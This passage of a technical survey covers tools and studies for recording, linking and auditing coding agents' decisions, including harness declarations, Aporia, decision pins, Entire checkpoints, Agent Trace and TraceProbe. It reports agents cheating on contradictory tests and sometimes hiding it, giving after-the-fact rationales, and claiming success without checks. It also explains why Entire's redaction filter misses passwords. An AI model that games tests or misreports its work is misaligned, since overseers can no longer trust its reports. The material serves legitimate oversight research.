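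The harness can partly check a declaration by its type. An agent that declares `collect-info`, `test-hypothesis` or `verify` commits to leaving the files unchanged. The harness compares the files before and after each call, so if the agent declares `test-hypothesis` and comments out a line in a test file, the harness flags a contradiction. It stores the declarations and the observed effects outside the agent's workspace, where the agent can't edit them.

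For file edits the agent gives only a reason, and the harness assigns the type itself. The central rounds of the payment run would look like this:

| Round | Type | Agent's reason | Effect observed by the harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | `change-state` (assigned) | "Return the earlier result for a repeated key; a database lock would hold a connection open while the provider answers" | Payment code and test file changed |
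| 4 | `verify` (declared) | "Check that the existing payment tests still pass" | No file changed; one of nine tests fails |
| 5 | `change-state` (assigned) | "Save successful charges only, so that a declined customer can try again" | Payment code changed |

The lock appears in round 3 because the agent in this invented example chose to mention it. The harness checks the length of a reason, not whether it names an alternative, so it would also have accepted "Return the earlier result for a repeated key". The `revert` type helps with abandoned code, but it doesn't apply here because the agent never wrote any code for the lock.

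Bobadilla and colleagues tested the design on tasks whose tests contradict the written specification. An agent can pass these tests only by cheating, so an honest one should report the contradiction. Two open-weight models, Qwen3-235B and Mistral Large 3, completed 400 runs and cheated in 49. Two people read the declared reasons without knowing which model had written them, and found that the agent had disclosed the cheating in 44 of the 49 runs (90%, with a 95% interval of 78% to 96%). The automatic comparison of types and effects flagged only three runs, all among those 44, so both methods missed the other five.

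The automatic check caught so little because the agents did most of their editing with file tools. They made 1,989 such edits and declared only 98 shell commands as `change-state`. The harness assigns the type of a file-tool edit, so there is no declaration from the agent to check against the edit's effects. Nearly all the benefit therefore came from people reading the reasons. Bobadilla and colleagues also didn't test agents without the required fields, so the 90% doesn't show how much the requirement added to what the agents would have written anyway.

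The agents declared 96.3% of their 3,714 shell commands read-only, so most entries explain why the agent looked at a file or ran a test. Someone who wants to know why the code uses a request key has to spend time reading through these to find the one entry that records the choice.

### Design questions for the developer

Aporia, an extension for the VS Code editor, has the developer make the decisions, whereas with Lore and the epistemic agent, the agent makes them and then explains them. Kasibatla, Pierce and colleagues built Aporia on Claude Code and describe it in *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (2026). The developer enters a goal, and an agent generates yes/no questions about it, each with arguments for both answers and links to the relevant code. The developer's answers go into an editable list called the Decision Bank. Aporia then generates a group of tests for each answer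 before an agent writes the code.

Aporia handles only decisions about behaviour that a test can check. "Lock or request key?" is a question about mechanism, so it has to become a question about what happens to a retry:

| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Goal | Stop duplicate charges when the app retries a payment |
| Question | Should a retry wait while the first request for the same purchase is in progress? |
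| Argument for yes | Otherwise both requests can reach the provider, and the customer pays twice |
| Argument for no | A waiting request holds a database connection open |
| Answer | No |
| Comment | Use the request key, without a lock |

This entry reproduces the agent's choice, but a developer who read the argument for "yes" would probably have chosen differently. Phrasing the question in terms of behaviour reveals the case the agent missed, but this only works if an agent generates that question, which isn't guaranteed. Developers can add decisions themselves, but only those they think of.

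Kasibatla and colleagues compared Aporia with Claude Code's usual workflow, in which the agent writes a plan and the developer approves it. Eight students and six professional software engineers each did one 25-minute task with each tool, and the order of tools and tasks varied between participants. The tasks extended a web application for managing conference papers, for instance by restricting who could see which details of a paper. Both tools used Claude Sonnet 4.6.

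Participants made 13.5 times as many decisions in response to a question with Aporia as with Claude Code, which is unsurprising because Aporia is built around questions and Claude Code asks them only occasionally. They made 2.99 times as many decisions overall (95% interval 2.69 to 3.32). The researchers had to divide the Claude Code chat messages into separate decisions by hand, which they acknowledge was partly subjective.

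How well participants knew their own code is a more useful measure. After each task, they described from memory the rules they had implemented, such as who could read a paper's reviews, and the researchers compared each description with the code. On average, 4.7% of the described rules contradicted the code with Aporia and 12.1% with Claude Code. Participants described between ten and eleven rules per task, so about one rule was wrong for every two people with Aporia, and more than one per person with Claude Code. A statistical model that adjusted for the task and its position in the session estimated that mismatches were 79% less likely with Aporia (interval 45% to 92%). The estimate is imprecise, but even a 45% reduction would be a substantial improvement. Participants didn't report a higher workload with Aporia.

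Participants rated the Decision Bank 4.4 out of 5 but the test suites 3.3, and 11 of the 14 said they didn't always engage with the tests. One participant admitted to "just kind of clicking yes" on some questions. The same person recorded a rule about excluding reviewers who had mentored or funded an author, although the application had no data on either. A Decision Bank can therefore contain answers that nobody considered and rules that the code can't apply.

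The participants were also describing code they had finished minutes earlier, so the study doesn't show whether the list would help a different developer a year later. Kasibatla and colleagues chose tasks with many open decisions and make no claim about bug fixes. For the payment fix, a developer might find a long series of questions excessive, even though one of them would have prevented the double charge.

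### A test that separates two readings

A passing test often doesn't show how the agent interpreted the request. *Pinning Decisions Before Failure* (Mitsui, 2026) gives the example of a function that computes the volume of a sphere. The request doesn't specify how to handle a negative radius, so the function could report an error or return a negative volume. A test with a radius of 3.5 passes either way, but one with a radius of −2 shows which interpretation the code follows.

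To measure how common such uninformative tests are, Mitsui built 40 small programming tasks, each with one open question and two reference programs that implement different answers. Three models each wrote five test suites per task, 600 in total, and Mitsui ran them on both programs. In 42.7% of the suites (31.0% to 49.5% depending on the model), no test distinguished the two programs. When asked to review the specification, code and tests together, a model named the open question in only 4 of 30 reviews. The payment agent's new test has the same weakness because it never sends overlapping requests.

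Mitsui's remedy is the decision pin. A model lists the questions a request leaves open. For each question, it writes two throwaway programs that should differ only in how they answer it, and proposes an input. A script runs both programs on the input and keeps the input only if the results differ. A person then chooses between the two results. The pin stores the question d, the input x and the chosen result v.

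For the payment fix, one throwaway program would use the request key alone, and the other would take a lock on the order before looking up the key. The pin might be:

- d: whether a retry waits while the first request for the same purchase is in progress
- x: two overlapping requests with the same key
- v: the provider receives one charge

Written out as a test, it looks like this:

```python
import threading
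from types import SimpleNamespace
import payments.charge as payment

class MemoryStore(dict):
    find = dict.get
    save = dict.__setitem__

class SlowProvider:
    def __init__(self):
        self.charges = []
        self.second_charge = threading.Barrier(2)

    def charge(self, customer, amount):
        self.charges.append(amount)
        try:
            # Answer when a second charge arrives, or after one second.
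            self.second_charge.wait(timeout=1)
        except threading.BrokenBarrierError:
            pass
        return SimpleNamespace(succeeded=True)

def test_overlapping_retry_is_charged_once(monkeypatch):
    provider = SlowProvider()
    monkeypatch.setattr(payment, "provider", provider)
    monkeypatch.setattr(payment, "results", MemoryStore())
    request = SimpleNamespace(order="A17", key="k1",
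                              customer="Ana", amount=20)
    attempts = [threading.Thread(target=payment.charge, args=[request])
                for _ in range(2)]
    for attempt in attempts:
        attempt.start()
    for attempt in attempts:
        attempt.join()
    assert len(provider.charges) == 1
```

The simulated provider delays the first request long enough for the second to overlap with it. With only the request key, both requests reach the provider and the test fails. Adding the lock lets only the first request through, so the test passes.

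To record the agent's actual choice, the developer would have to set v to two charges, which nobody would do knowingly. Seeing the two results side by side makes it obvious that what looked like a technical preference is a mistake. But the pin doesn't include the agent's argument about database connections or any mention of the lock. A program that marked the key as "in progress" before contacting the provider could also pass, without holding a connection open. It's useful for a later developer to have that freedom, but the reason for rejecting the lock has to be recorded elsewhere.

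Mitsui tried the method with Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5. When the models listed the questions and proposed an input for each, the inputs separated the reference programs in 77.5% of tasks for one model and 90% for the other. Adding the throwaway programs raised both figures to 92.5%. After Mitsui excluded inputs that had exposed some other difference, or that the experiment hadn't stored properly, usable pins remained for 85% and 90% of tasks.

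Mitsui then applied the pins to 703 programs that the models had written independently. The pins agreed with the benchmark's own classification for 96% and 97% of them. One pin rejected ten correct programs because it relied on a difference caused by a bug in a reference program. Another accepted four programs that crashed by accident, because it couldn't distinguish a crash from a deliberate error message. A person therefore still has to check that the input tests the intended question.

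Mitsui didn't measure the burden on developers. It may be considerable, because only 37% to 40% of the points that remained after the check concerned the decision built into the task, and the rest would also have reached the developer as questions. Each task was a single function with one planted question, and none involved overlapping requests. The payment test therefore applies the idea in a setting where nobody has measured how reliably a model could construct such a pin.

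### Recording at the time or summarising afterwards

An agent that writes its explanation at commit time already knows how the work turned out. It can give a reason that fits the finished code but played no part in the choice. For the payment fix, it might write that it chose the request key for simplicity, although its stated concern in round 3 was database connections. Jarmak similarly distinguishes reassessing a decision on its original inputs, which can test the decision, from asking a model to invent a rationale afterwards.

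Finished code is an unreliable source even for identifying which decisions were made. Wu gave models a request and the resulting program and asked them to list the implicit assumptions. The best open-source configuration scored 0.66 out of 1 on F1, which combines the share of listed assumptions that were correct with the share of real assumptions that the model found. Identifying the alternatives an agent considered would be even harder, because the code may contain no trace of them.

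Wang and Zhang instead question the agent just before it writes code. Their method, SatisFix, sends a message presented as coming from the people who wrote the task and may revise it, asking where the agent has concluded that it could handle a requirement differently, what it chose and why. A second message tells the agent that the task will stay as it is and asks it to reconsider each choice. In the cattrs case, the agent answered the first message by reporting that its merge violated a strict reading of the requirement. After the second, it changed its design, and this time the code passed all 69 tests.

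On 113 long programming tasks, the method raised GPT-5.6-Luna's average success rate over four runs from 44.3% to 50.2%, and the cost per task from $0.64 to $0.90. The wording mattered as well as the timing. When Wang and Zhang asked the question directly, without presenting the agent as an adviser to the task's authors, the success rate was 43.4%, the same as without any question, compared with 49.6% for the full method. Each version was run only once and the difference was seven tasks, so its size is uncertain. A higher success rate doesn't show that the agent reported all its choices, or reported them truthfully.

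A harness can also require an agent to form a hypothesis before it commits a change. Meng, Namazov and colleagues (2026), in *Making Software Meaningful*, describe rules that let an agent try any change but commit it only if the agent has linked it to a hypothesis formed beforehand. The hypothesis must include a prediction, so the record shows when a result improved for a different reason than the agent expected. They used such rules in three automated research projects and report that the agents still got useful results, but they describe no controlled comparison with agents working without them.

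These findings favour recording early, but no study recorded the same decisions both ways and compared the accounts. Early records also go out of date. In round 3 the payment agent decided to save every result, and in round 5 it reversed that decision. A reader who found only the round 3 entry would get the design wrong, whereas a commit message would describe the final version.

A team can combine the two by having the agent, before it edits the code, record each significant choice, the alternatives, and who decided. When a later step overturns a choice, the agent marks the old entry as superseded and links it to the new one, as in an architecture decision record. When it commits, the agent copies the entries still in force into the commit message instead of writing a new explanation. For the payment fix, the agent would mark the round 3 decision to save every result as superseded by round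 5, and copy its original argument against the lock into the commit message word for word.

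## Linking the record to commits and lines

Copying the argument against the lock into the commit message keeps that decision with the code, but a later developer who wants to see the failed test or the rest of the run still has to get from the repository to the transcript. A commit-level link connects a whole change to the session that produced it. A line-level link connects a line, such as `if result.succeeded`, to the conversation in which an agent wrote it, even if the rest of the file came from other sessions and people.

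### From a commit to a session

The simplest link is a commit trailer containing a URL. GitHub's Copilot coding agent runs in the cloud and works in the background on tasks people assign to it. In March 2026, GitHub began adding an `Agent-Logs-Url` trailer to the agent's commits, with a link to the full session logs, according to GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs*. The commit lists Copilot as author and the person who assigned the task as co-author. GitHub can add this link easily because it runs the agent and keeps the logs.

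The work of an agent on a laptop is harder to link to commits, because the developer may commit by hand hours after the agent has finished and may include their own edits. Entire, an open-source command-line tool from a company of the same name, handles this case with checkpoints. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the context behind a commit: the prompts, the transcript, the tool calls, a list of changed files and a breakdown of which changes came from the agent. The tool adds the checkpoint's ID to the commit message in an `Entire-Checkpoint` trailer.

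It collects this information through hooks, commands that the harness or Git runs at fixed events. Danjou, in *How Entire Works Under the Hood*, describes them after having Claude Code explain the tool's source code. For the payment fix, they would work like this:

1. The developer sends the request. Before the agent starts, a hook records any edits the developer has made since the last checkpoint, so that the tool doesn't credit them to the agent.
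2. The agent finishes. A hook reads the transcript, extracts the prompts and the list of edited files, and saves a snapshot of the project on a hidden local branch, called a shadow branch.
3. The developer commits. One hook adds the trailer, and another copies the session data into permanent checkpoint storage.
4. The developer pushes the commit to the shared repository, and the tool pushes the checkpoint along with it.

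The checkpoints are stored in the same Git repository as the code but outside its source branches. Danjou describes a single shared branch for them, `entire/checkpoints/v1`, which projects that adopted the tool before version 0.10.0 still use. According to Entire's *Checkpoint Storage*, newer projects by default give each checkpoint its own ref, a named pointer in Git, so that several agents can save their work without competing to update one branch.

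One session can produce several commits, each with its own checkpoint, and one checkpoint can draw on several sessions. If the hooks didn't run, a developer can attach a session to a checkpoint afterwards, but the link's reliability then depends on the developer remembering the right session.

### From a line to a conversation

Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026) is a proposed common format for line-level links, meant for any vendor's tools. (Cursor makes a code editor with a built-in agent.) A trace record contains a list of files. Each file has a list of the conversations that contributed to it, and each conversation has a list of the line ranges it produced. A record for the payment fix might look like this, leaving out the test file:

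```json
{
  "version": "0.1",
  "id": "7b1f2c9e-3a54-4d0b-9c86-12f5e7a8d3b4",
  "timestamp": "2026-10-02T12:10:08Z",
  "vcs": {
    "type": "git",
    "revision": "4e7a91c2d05b83f6a1c97e20b4d8365f0a9c1e72"
  },
  "files": [{
    "path": "payments/charge.py",
    "conversations": [{
      "url": "file:///home/ana/transcripts/pay-01.jsonl",
      "contributor": {
        "type": "ai",
        "model_id": "example-provider/model-a"
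      },
      "ranges": [{
        "start_line": 13,
        "end_line": 19,
        "content_hash": "murmur3:5c1d70ea"
      }]
    }]
  }]
}
```

The contributor type can be `human`, `ai`, `mixed` or `unknown`. The `mixed` type covers code written by an agent and edited by a person, or the reverse. A range can override the contributor set for its conversation, for instance when one agent hands over to another. The content hash covers only the lines in the range, which helps a tool find them again if they move.

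Much of this is optional. A valid record needs neither `vcs` nor `url`, and the specification's minimal example shows only that an AI wrote lines 1 to 50 of a file. Such a record is enough to count agent-written lines, but a reader can't use it to find the commit or conversation. There is also only one field for the model, so if a gateway substitutes another model, as in Hou and colleagues' test, a tool has to put one of the two names in the free-form metadata.

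The format has changed little since Cursor proposed it. In November 2026 the published version was still 0.1.0, a request for comments dated January 2026. The schema, which defines a valid record, rejects the version number "0.1.0" used in the specification's own examples, because it allows only two-part version numbers. Thoughtworks (2026), a technology consultancy, rated Agent Trace "Assess" in April and reported "early signals of adoption". It listed Cline and OpenCode as supporting the format and Git AI as implementing it, but gave no usage figures. Git AI, an open-source Git extension, describes its own layout, with files and line ranges in one part and session details in another. A team that wants two tools to exchange records should therefore test whether they can.

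### Looking up one line

Suppose that months after the payment fix, other developers have added three lines at the top of the file, which moved the condition `if result.succeeded` from line 17 to line 20. Someone now wants to know where the condition came from.

The first step is `git blame`, the Git command that shows which commit last changed each line. With the option `-n`, it also shows the line's position in that commit:

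```text
$ git blame -n -L 20,20 payments/charge.py
4e7a91c2 17 (Ana Ruiz 2026-10-02 14:10:07 +0200 20)     if result.succeeded:
```

The output shows the revision (4e7a91c2), the old line number (17) and the current one (20). The name belongs to the developer who made the commit, and nothing here indicates that an agent wrote the line.

The second step is to find the trace record for that revision. Where to look depends on the tool, because Agent Trace doesn't define how to store records.

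The third step is to find the file and the range that contains the line. The ranges use line numbers from the recorded revision, so the number to look up is 17, which falls within 13 to 19. Looking up 20 would find nothing here, and in a file with many ranges it could lead to the wrong conversation.

The fourth step is to open the conversation, session `pay-01`, at the address in `url`. In this example the address points to a file on Ana's laptop, so only she can open it.

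Attribution shows only that an agent wrote the line and in which conversation. To learn why, the reader still has to find the edit in round 5 of the transcript and the failed test in round 4. If the agent had made the edit without comment, the link would still work, but the reader would have to guess the reason from the test output. The rejected database lock is even harder to find this way because no line of code links to it.

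Some tools shorten the lookup. For example, Entire's experimental `entire why` command goes directly from a file and line number to the prompt, session and checkpoint behind that line.

### Links to part of a conversation

A link to a whole session can leave a lot of reading, especially if the session covers several unrelated tasks.

Git AI makes the link more precise by recording what changed after each tool call. According to its *Changelog*, it used to link a line only to its session, which proved too coarse to be useful, and now links it to the exact tool call. In the payment example, lines 17 and 18 would link to the edit in round 5, which added the condition and indented the line below it. The other five lines of the range would link to round 3.

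Tracybot, an extension for the VS Code editor, links a line to a group of prompts instead. Albu, Araújo Veras Rosa and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tracybot* that the prompt that triggers an edit is often uninformative. A developer might discuss the lock and the request key with the agent and then write "go with the second option". Tracybot therefore groups this build prompt and the planning prompts before it into a "Tasklet". OpenCode has separate modes for planning and building, so Tracybot uses the mode to distinguish planning prompts from build prompts. For Claude Code and Codex, it treats up to five earlier prompts that changed no files as planning. That rule can include an unrelated question or miss the start of a longer discussion.

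A Tasklet also contains the agent's responses. Tracybot can read every message in an OpenCode session, but with Claude Code and Codex it takes the response from the event that ends the agent's reply. A remark in the middle of a run, such as the argument against the lock in round 3, may therefore be missing. Developers can export a Tasklet as an architecture decision record. Tracybot fills in the prompts, the options the agent offered and the developer's choice, but leaves the reasons blank for the developer to write.

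The evidence for Tracybot consists of opinions. Albu and colleagues showed an early version to a focus group of seven people and later surveyed 24, of whom 19 had at most two years of professional experience. On a six-point scale, 21 of the 24 rated Tasklets 4 or higher for clearly representing a developer's intent, and 17 rated the interface 4 or higher for being intuitive. The survey participants judged the tool from screenshots without using it, so the study doesn't show whether it helps people understand a change better or find a line's origin faster.

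TraceCoder (Alssadi, Syed and colleagues, 2026) is a research prototype that connects code to the test failure that led to it. It is a complete coding agent that writes a program, has a model write tests for it, and repairs the program when tests fail. It stores the program as snippets in a database. When a repair changes a snippet, TraceCoder adds a row with the failed test, its output and the round, and it also stores the model's explanation of the repair. For `if result.succeeded`, the row would contain the fact a later developer most needs, the failed test from round 4.

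Each snippet has a position key, a piece of text that sorts in the order of the code. If one snippet has the key `k` and the next has `l`, a snippet inserted between them gets a key such as `kV`, which sorts between the two. Another key always fits between two existing ones, so an insertion never changes the keys of the surrounding code. Insertions do shift the line numbers of the code that follows, which is why the lookup above had to translate 20 back into 17.

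Alssadi and colleagues ran TraceCoder on small, single-file Python tasks such as converting Roman numerals. In 20 tasks with Gemini 2.0 Flash, an average of 20.7% of snippets had a recorded failure. In 30 tasks where Grok-3-beta wrote the code and DeepSeek-V3 wrote the tests, the average was 30.0%. The databases averaged 47 KB in the first set and 54 KB in the second, excluding one run that reached 5,672 KB. These figures measure how much history the system stored, not whether the history was correct or helped anyone. Oddly, seven of the 18 tasks in the second set that reportedly needed no repair still show a failure for 25% of their snippets. Every percentage in that set is also a multiple of 25, possibly because most programs had only about four snippets, so a snippet may cover many lines.

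The link can also lead to a faulty test. In several runs, the model that wrote the tests gave the wrong expected output. One test required a program to print "0" when asked for zero Fibonacci numbers. A developer who traces a change to a failed test still has to check that the test was right.

### When Git replaces the commit

Developers often tidy a project's history before they merge a change. A rebase copies a series of commits onto a newer version of the project, which gives each copy a new hash. A squash merge combines several commits into one. Links that depend on the old hashes then no longer lead to commits in the project's history.

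Trailers survive a rebase because Git copies the commit message that contains them. Entire's checkpoint ID doesn't depend on the commit's hash, so the copied trailer still links to the checkpoint. A squash merge, however, creates a new commit with a new message. Danjou reports that the old trailers disappear, which leaves the checkpoints in storage with no link from the merged commit. An `Agent-Logs-Url` trailer can be lost in the same way. Whoever merges the change can prevent this by copying the trailers into the new message.

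Git AI and Tracybot use Git notes, short texts that Git stores separately and attaches to a commit by its hash. A note doesn't clutter the commit message, but a rebase or squash leaves it on the old commit, so the tool has to move it. After a rebase, Git AI goes through the new commits in order and matches their lines to the sessions that wrote them, even if someone reordered the code while resolving a conflict. After a squash, it merges the attributions of all the old commits. Tracybot attaches a new note when a developer amends or rebases a commit, but Albu and colleagues don't describe any handling of squash merges.

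Agent Trace doesn't define how to handle rebases and merges, and leaves this to the tools that implement it. Rebases are less of a problem in Jujutsu, an alternative to Git, because each change keeps the same ID through a rebase. Agent Trace accepts that ID in place of a commit hash.

Git AI has published no error rate for its matching, but its changelog shows that matching is difficult. Several teams found that squash merges, rebases and pull requests from forks had dropped notes or credited lines to the wrong author. Git AI fixed those cases, and later rewrote the whole mechanism after some teams lost attribution under heavy load. It now tests the mechanism with random sequences of history changes. Renaming a file with `git mv` is still a known gap. A team can test its own setup by squash-merging a small change and then trying to look up the record for one of the changed lines.

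### When someone changes the line

Reformatting, moving or editing code leaves the old commits intact but can change which commit `git blame` returns. Suppose Ana switches the payment file from four-space to two-space indentation. Blame now returns her formatting commit for the line `if result.succeeded`, and that commit has no trace record. The `-w` option makes blame ignore whitespace changes, but it doesn't help if she also renames `result`.

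Tracybot is meant to ignore small edits of both kinds. It compares the old and new versions of each changed block using BLEU, a machine translation score that measures how many short word sequences two texts share. If the score is above 0.75, Tracybot still attributes the lines to the agent. If a person has changed the block enough to bring the score below that, it attributes them to a human. Tracybot also keeps a list of earlier Tasklets for each line, so the conversation that produced the original version can still be found after an agent changes the line again.

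The score measures similar wording, not similar behaviour. If a developer renames one variable in a long block and reverses a condition, the block may still score above 0.75, and Tracybot would attribute the reversed condition to the agent. More than 83% of survey participants agreed with Tracybot's attribution in four of five scenarios. Albu and colleagues take this as support for the threshold, but they didn't compare it with other thresholds. Some participants found a choice between human and agent too simple for code that both had written, and asked for a layered view.

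Git AI records what a person changes between agent runs as human-authored, so it may credit a line to Ana after she renames a variable in it, whereas Tracybot would still credit the line to the agent. Two tools can therefore report different shares of agent-written code for the same file, and a manager who compares teams that use different tools is partly comparing how those tools define agent-written code.

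Agent Trace relies on the content hash to track moved code. If a developer moves lines 13 to 19 to another file unchanged, a tool can hash blocks of the new file and find the match. The match fails if the developer changes a single character or moves only four of the seven lines. The hash of a very short range, such as `return result`, would match in many places. TraceCoder avoids hashes by marking the old snippet as disabled and storing its key with the new snippet, which links the new snippet to the old one's history. It can do this because it makes every change itself, whereas ordinary projects have many editors and tools.

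### Where the conversation is stored

A link that survives all of this is still useless if the reader can't open what it leads to.

| Storage | Example | Lasts until | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor's server | Copilot's session logs | The vendor removes the log or changes the address | People to whom the vendor grants access |
| Repository | Entire's checkpoints | Someone deletes it from the shared repository and every copy | Everyone who can read the repository |
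| Developer's machine | Claude Code's transcripts | The harness deletes it or the machine is replaced | The developer and programs running under the same account |

The trailer that GitHub calls a "permanent link" will last as long as the commit, but the log it links to will last only as long as GitHub keeps it. The announcement gives no retention period, so a team that needs the record for years should ask GitHub for one or export the logs.

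Git AI keeps the map from lines to sessions with the repository, but stores the transcripts on the developer's machine, in its own cloud or on a server that the company runs. In the cloud version, only the person who created a session can read its raw transcript. This protects developers, but a colleague may find out which session wrote a line and be unable to read the transcript. Reviewers may not see the map either, because according to Git AI, GitHub accepts Git notes but, unlike GitLab, doesn't display them on its website. The changelog says that Git AI is now part of OpenAI, so teams that chose it as a neutral tool now depend on an agent vendor for the hosted part.

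Storing everything in the repository keeps the code and its history together, but it takes up space and can lose data in very busy projects. Danjou found no policy for removing old checkpoints from the shared branch, so sessions from abandoned work accumulate there. Git AI reports that some developers' notes failed to reach the shared copy in repositories receiving about 1,000 commits an hour, and it now offers a separate database for such projects.

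The larger drawback is that the record exposes agent sessions to other people. Entire's *Security & Privacy* warns that anyone who can read a repository can read its checkpoints, which in a public repository means everyone. Researchers have already built a collection of agent sessions, SWE-chat, from Entire's logs. The tool removes suspected secrets before it saves a checkpoint, but its documentation tells users to "treat redaction as a safety net rather than a guarantee." That caution is justified, given that Khan and K S found text resembling secrets in 16 of 45 sessions.

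Some secrets get past the tool's filters. The first filter looks for runs of at least 10 letters and digits with a Shannon entropy above 4.5, where entropy measures how varied the characters are. If the tool computes entropy from the characters in each run, as is usual, a run of n characters can score at most log₂ n, so a password of 22 characters or fewer can't trigger this filter, however random it is (log₂ 22 ≈ 4.46). Other filters catch such a password if it has a known format or follows a name such as `DB_PASSWORD`, but they may miss one that a developer mentions in an ordinary sentence.

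The tool does not filter screenshots in a transcript, so any customer data they show reaches the shared repository. The filters for email addresses and phone numbers are off by default. An optional model that detects names works only with the older shared branch, so projects on the current default storage push their checkpoints without that check. The shadow branches contain unfiltered copies of the source files. The tool never pushes these branches, but a developer could do so by mistake.

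Entire recommends a private repository for sensitive work. A public project can instead send its checkpoints to a separate private repository, but this doesn't automatically cover outside contributors. If the setting appears to have been copied along with the project, Entire ignores it and pushes the contributor's checkpoints to the same place as their code, usually a public copy of the project. Contributors can turn off checkpoint pushing, which keeps the conversation on their own machine but leaves the trailer in the public commit.

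## Finding the step where a run went wrong

A reader with access to the transcript still has to find the step where the run went wrong. For *TrajAudit*, Wang, Xie and Huo (2026) collected 102 failed runs of coding agents on real software tasks. The runs averaged 52 steps and about 290,000 characters, roughly the length of a short novel, and tool output made up three quarters of the text. Reading a whole transcript is slow, and jumping to the first error message often leads to the wrong step.

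### A procedure for reading one run

1. Reduce the log to one line per step, with the type of action and its effect.
2. Mark the phases, such as understanding the task, implementing, debugging and validating.
3. Start from the failure and work backwards. Find the step that produced the wrong result, then the decision that led to that step, and continue until the earlier steps contain no error. Along this chain, look for the first claim or assumption that the request, the code and the observations don't support.
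4. Work forwards from that claim and list the edits, tests and decisions that relied on it.
5. Compare the run with a successful run on the same task, if there is one, and check whether the two separate at that claim.

The labels for the first two steps come from TraceProbe, which Shu, Chong and colleagues (2026) describe in *What Resolve Rate Hides*. The backward search is the method annotators used in *CodeTracer* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026). Neither study tested the whole sequence.

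Suppose a customer pays twice after the payment fix because a retry overlapped with the first request. The reduced log looks like this:

| Round | Action | Effect | Phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search | Finds the payment code | Understand |
| 2 | File read | Shows that the function ignores the request key | Understand |
| 3 | File write | Applied; round 5 replaces part of it | Implement |
| 4 | Command | One of nine tests fails | Validate |
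| 5 | File write | Survives to the end | Debug |
| 6 | Command | Nine of nine tests pass | Validate |

Tracing the second charge backwards leads to the key lookup that the agent wrote in round 3. The lookup works only if the first request has finished before the retry arrives. The agent never stated this assumption, and nothing it had read supported it.

Tracing the assumption forwards shows that the new test also relied on it, so the pass in round 6 is no evidence about how the code handles overlapping requests. The only error in the log is a failed test for declined cards in round 4, which the agent fixed. A reader who started from that error would have investigated the wrong problem.

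### Labelling steps and comparing runs

TraceProbe automates the first two steps and the comparison. It converts logs from different harnesses into nine action types: file read, file write, search, command, plan, navigate, fetch, reason and starting a sub-agent. Fixed rules then label each action's effect. For example, an edit is labelled "survived" if it is still there at the end of the run and "reverted" if a later edit to the same file overwrote it. A read or search is "justified" if it reached a relevant file and "off-anchor" if it didn't.

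In a benchmark, the relevant files are those that the reference solution changes. Ordinary projects have no reference solution, so TraceProbe can infer relevance from the edits that survived and from references in tests and imports. This is risky for a failed run, because a file the agent edited by mistake would count as relevant.

TraceProbe also searches each run for anti-patterns, which are recurring signs of unproductive work. Shu and colleagues applied it to 2,500 runs by five combinations of harness and model on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks from real Python projects. They then applied the same rules to 1,330 runs on the 266 Python tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark.

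| Anti-pattern | Rule | Successful runs (Verified) | Failed runs (Verified) | More common in failed runs on Pro? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search loop | Ten or more searches or reads in a row, with no edit or test | 41.1% | 56.1% | Yes |
| Re-read churn | Three reads of one file within ten actions, with no edit to it | 34.0% | 44.7% | Yes, but less clearly |
| Tool oscillation | Two or more cycles of reading a file, making an edit that fails or gets reverted, and reading it again | 5.0% | 8.8% | No |
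| Unsupported completion claim | The final message reports success, with no passing check after the last edit | 7.6% | 9.5% | No |
| No final validation | No test or similar check at the end of the run | 63.2% | 58.2% | Yes |

Only the search loop was a fairly stable sign of failure. It appeared in 34.2% of runs on easy tasks and 67.6% on hard ones, so it may partly reflect task difficulty. It also appeared in 41.1% of successful runs, so a search loop is a reason to look at a run more closely but doesn't explain why it failed. The payment run contains none of these patterns.

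To compare two runs, TraceProbe finds the longest series of matching actions that appear in the same order in both, and treats the rest as differences. Shu and colleagues compared failed runs with successful runs on the same task. The first difference in which functions the runs worked on came a median of about 20 steps before the failed run ended. That could be early enough to guide an inspection, though a difference isn't necessarily an error.

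The choice of files is a weaker clue. With GPT-5.4 as the model, failed runs in one harness selected different files from successful runs in the other in 95.0% of comparisons. But the two harnesses, Codex and OpenCode, also differed in 93.0% of comparisons that weren't limited to failures. It is therefore better to compare a failed run with a successful one from the same harness and model where possible, because otherwise many of the differences may come from how the harnesses work.

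*TraceView* (Sajadi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) presents a graphical display for reading a single run. One view has a node for each step, coloured by the type of action. A more detailed view splits each step into thought, action and result, and connects them with labelled lines. For example, if a test fails and the agent draws the wrong conclusion, the line from the result to the next thought can be labelled "misinterpretation". Users can filter the lines by label and click a node to read the original text.

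People have to add these labels themselves unless the run comes with them. An earlier research team needed months to label 14,000 such relations in 120 runs, so the work is hard to justify for an ordinary bug.

Five computer science researchers tried TraceView and filled in a survey. All rated it 4 or 5 out of 5 for being more efficient than raw logs. The median rating for understanding the graph without guessing was 4, but one participant gave a 1. Participants asked for short summaries on the nodes instead of identifiers such as "T0".

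The survey was meant to reveal confusing labels, which five people can do, but five are too few to establish that the display works. Even if they had been a random sample of users, five favourable ratings out of five would be compatible with only about half of all users agreeing. The survey also recorded opinions and didn't measure whether participants found errors faster or more often with the display than with a raw log.

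### False claims behind wrong patches

A reader who looks for unsupported claims will find far too many. In *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) had four models attempt the same 100 SWE-bench Pro tasks in one harness, for 400 runs in total. They used open-weight models because commercial ones usually don't expose their full reasoning text.

Another model, GPT-5.6 Luna, went through the reasoning text step by step and listed the claims about the task that evidence could confirm or refute. These covered how the existing code behaves, where it falls short, what the task requires, and whether a particular fix would work. The model had to quote the passage behind each claim and had no access to the reference solution or the test results. It listed 76,537 claims, an average of 191 per run. Two of the researchers checked 2,149 of them and accepted 93.3%.

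An agent running on the same model then checked each claim against a fresh copy of the original repository and the documentation of the libraries involved. It could run code and had to cite its evidence. It judged 11.2% of the claims false and couldn't decide on 7.1%. The researchers confirmed 773 of the 896 "false" verdicts they checked (86.3%), which lowers the estimated share of false claims to 9.6%. They didn't look for false claims that the agent missed, so they treat that figure as a lower bound.

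The models were wrong about requirements less often (5.5% of claims) than about existing code (13.5%) or proposed fixes (14.7%). Only 11.3% of the confirmed false claims referred to something that didn't exist or was the wrong object. More than half named the right function, field or file but misdescribed its behaviour. Looking up the name won't catch most of these errors, so a reader has to follow the code or run it.

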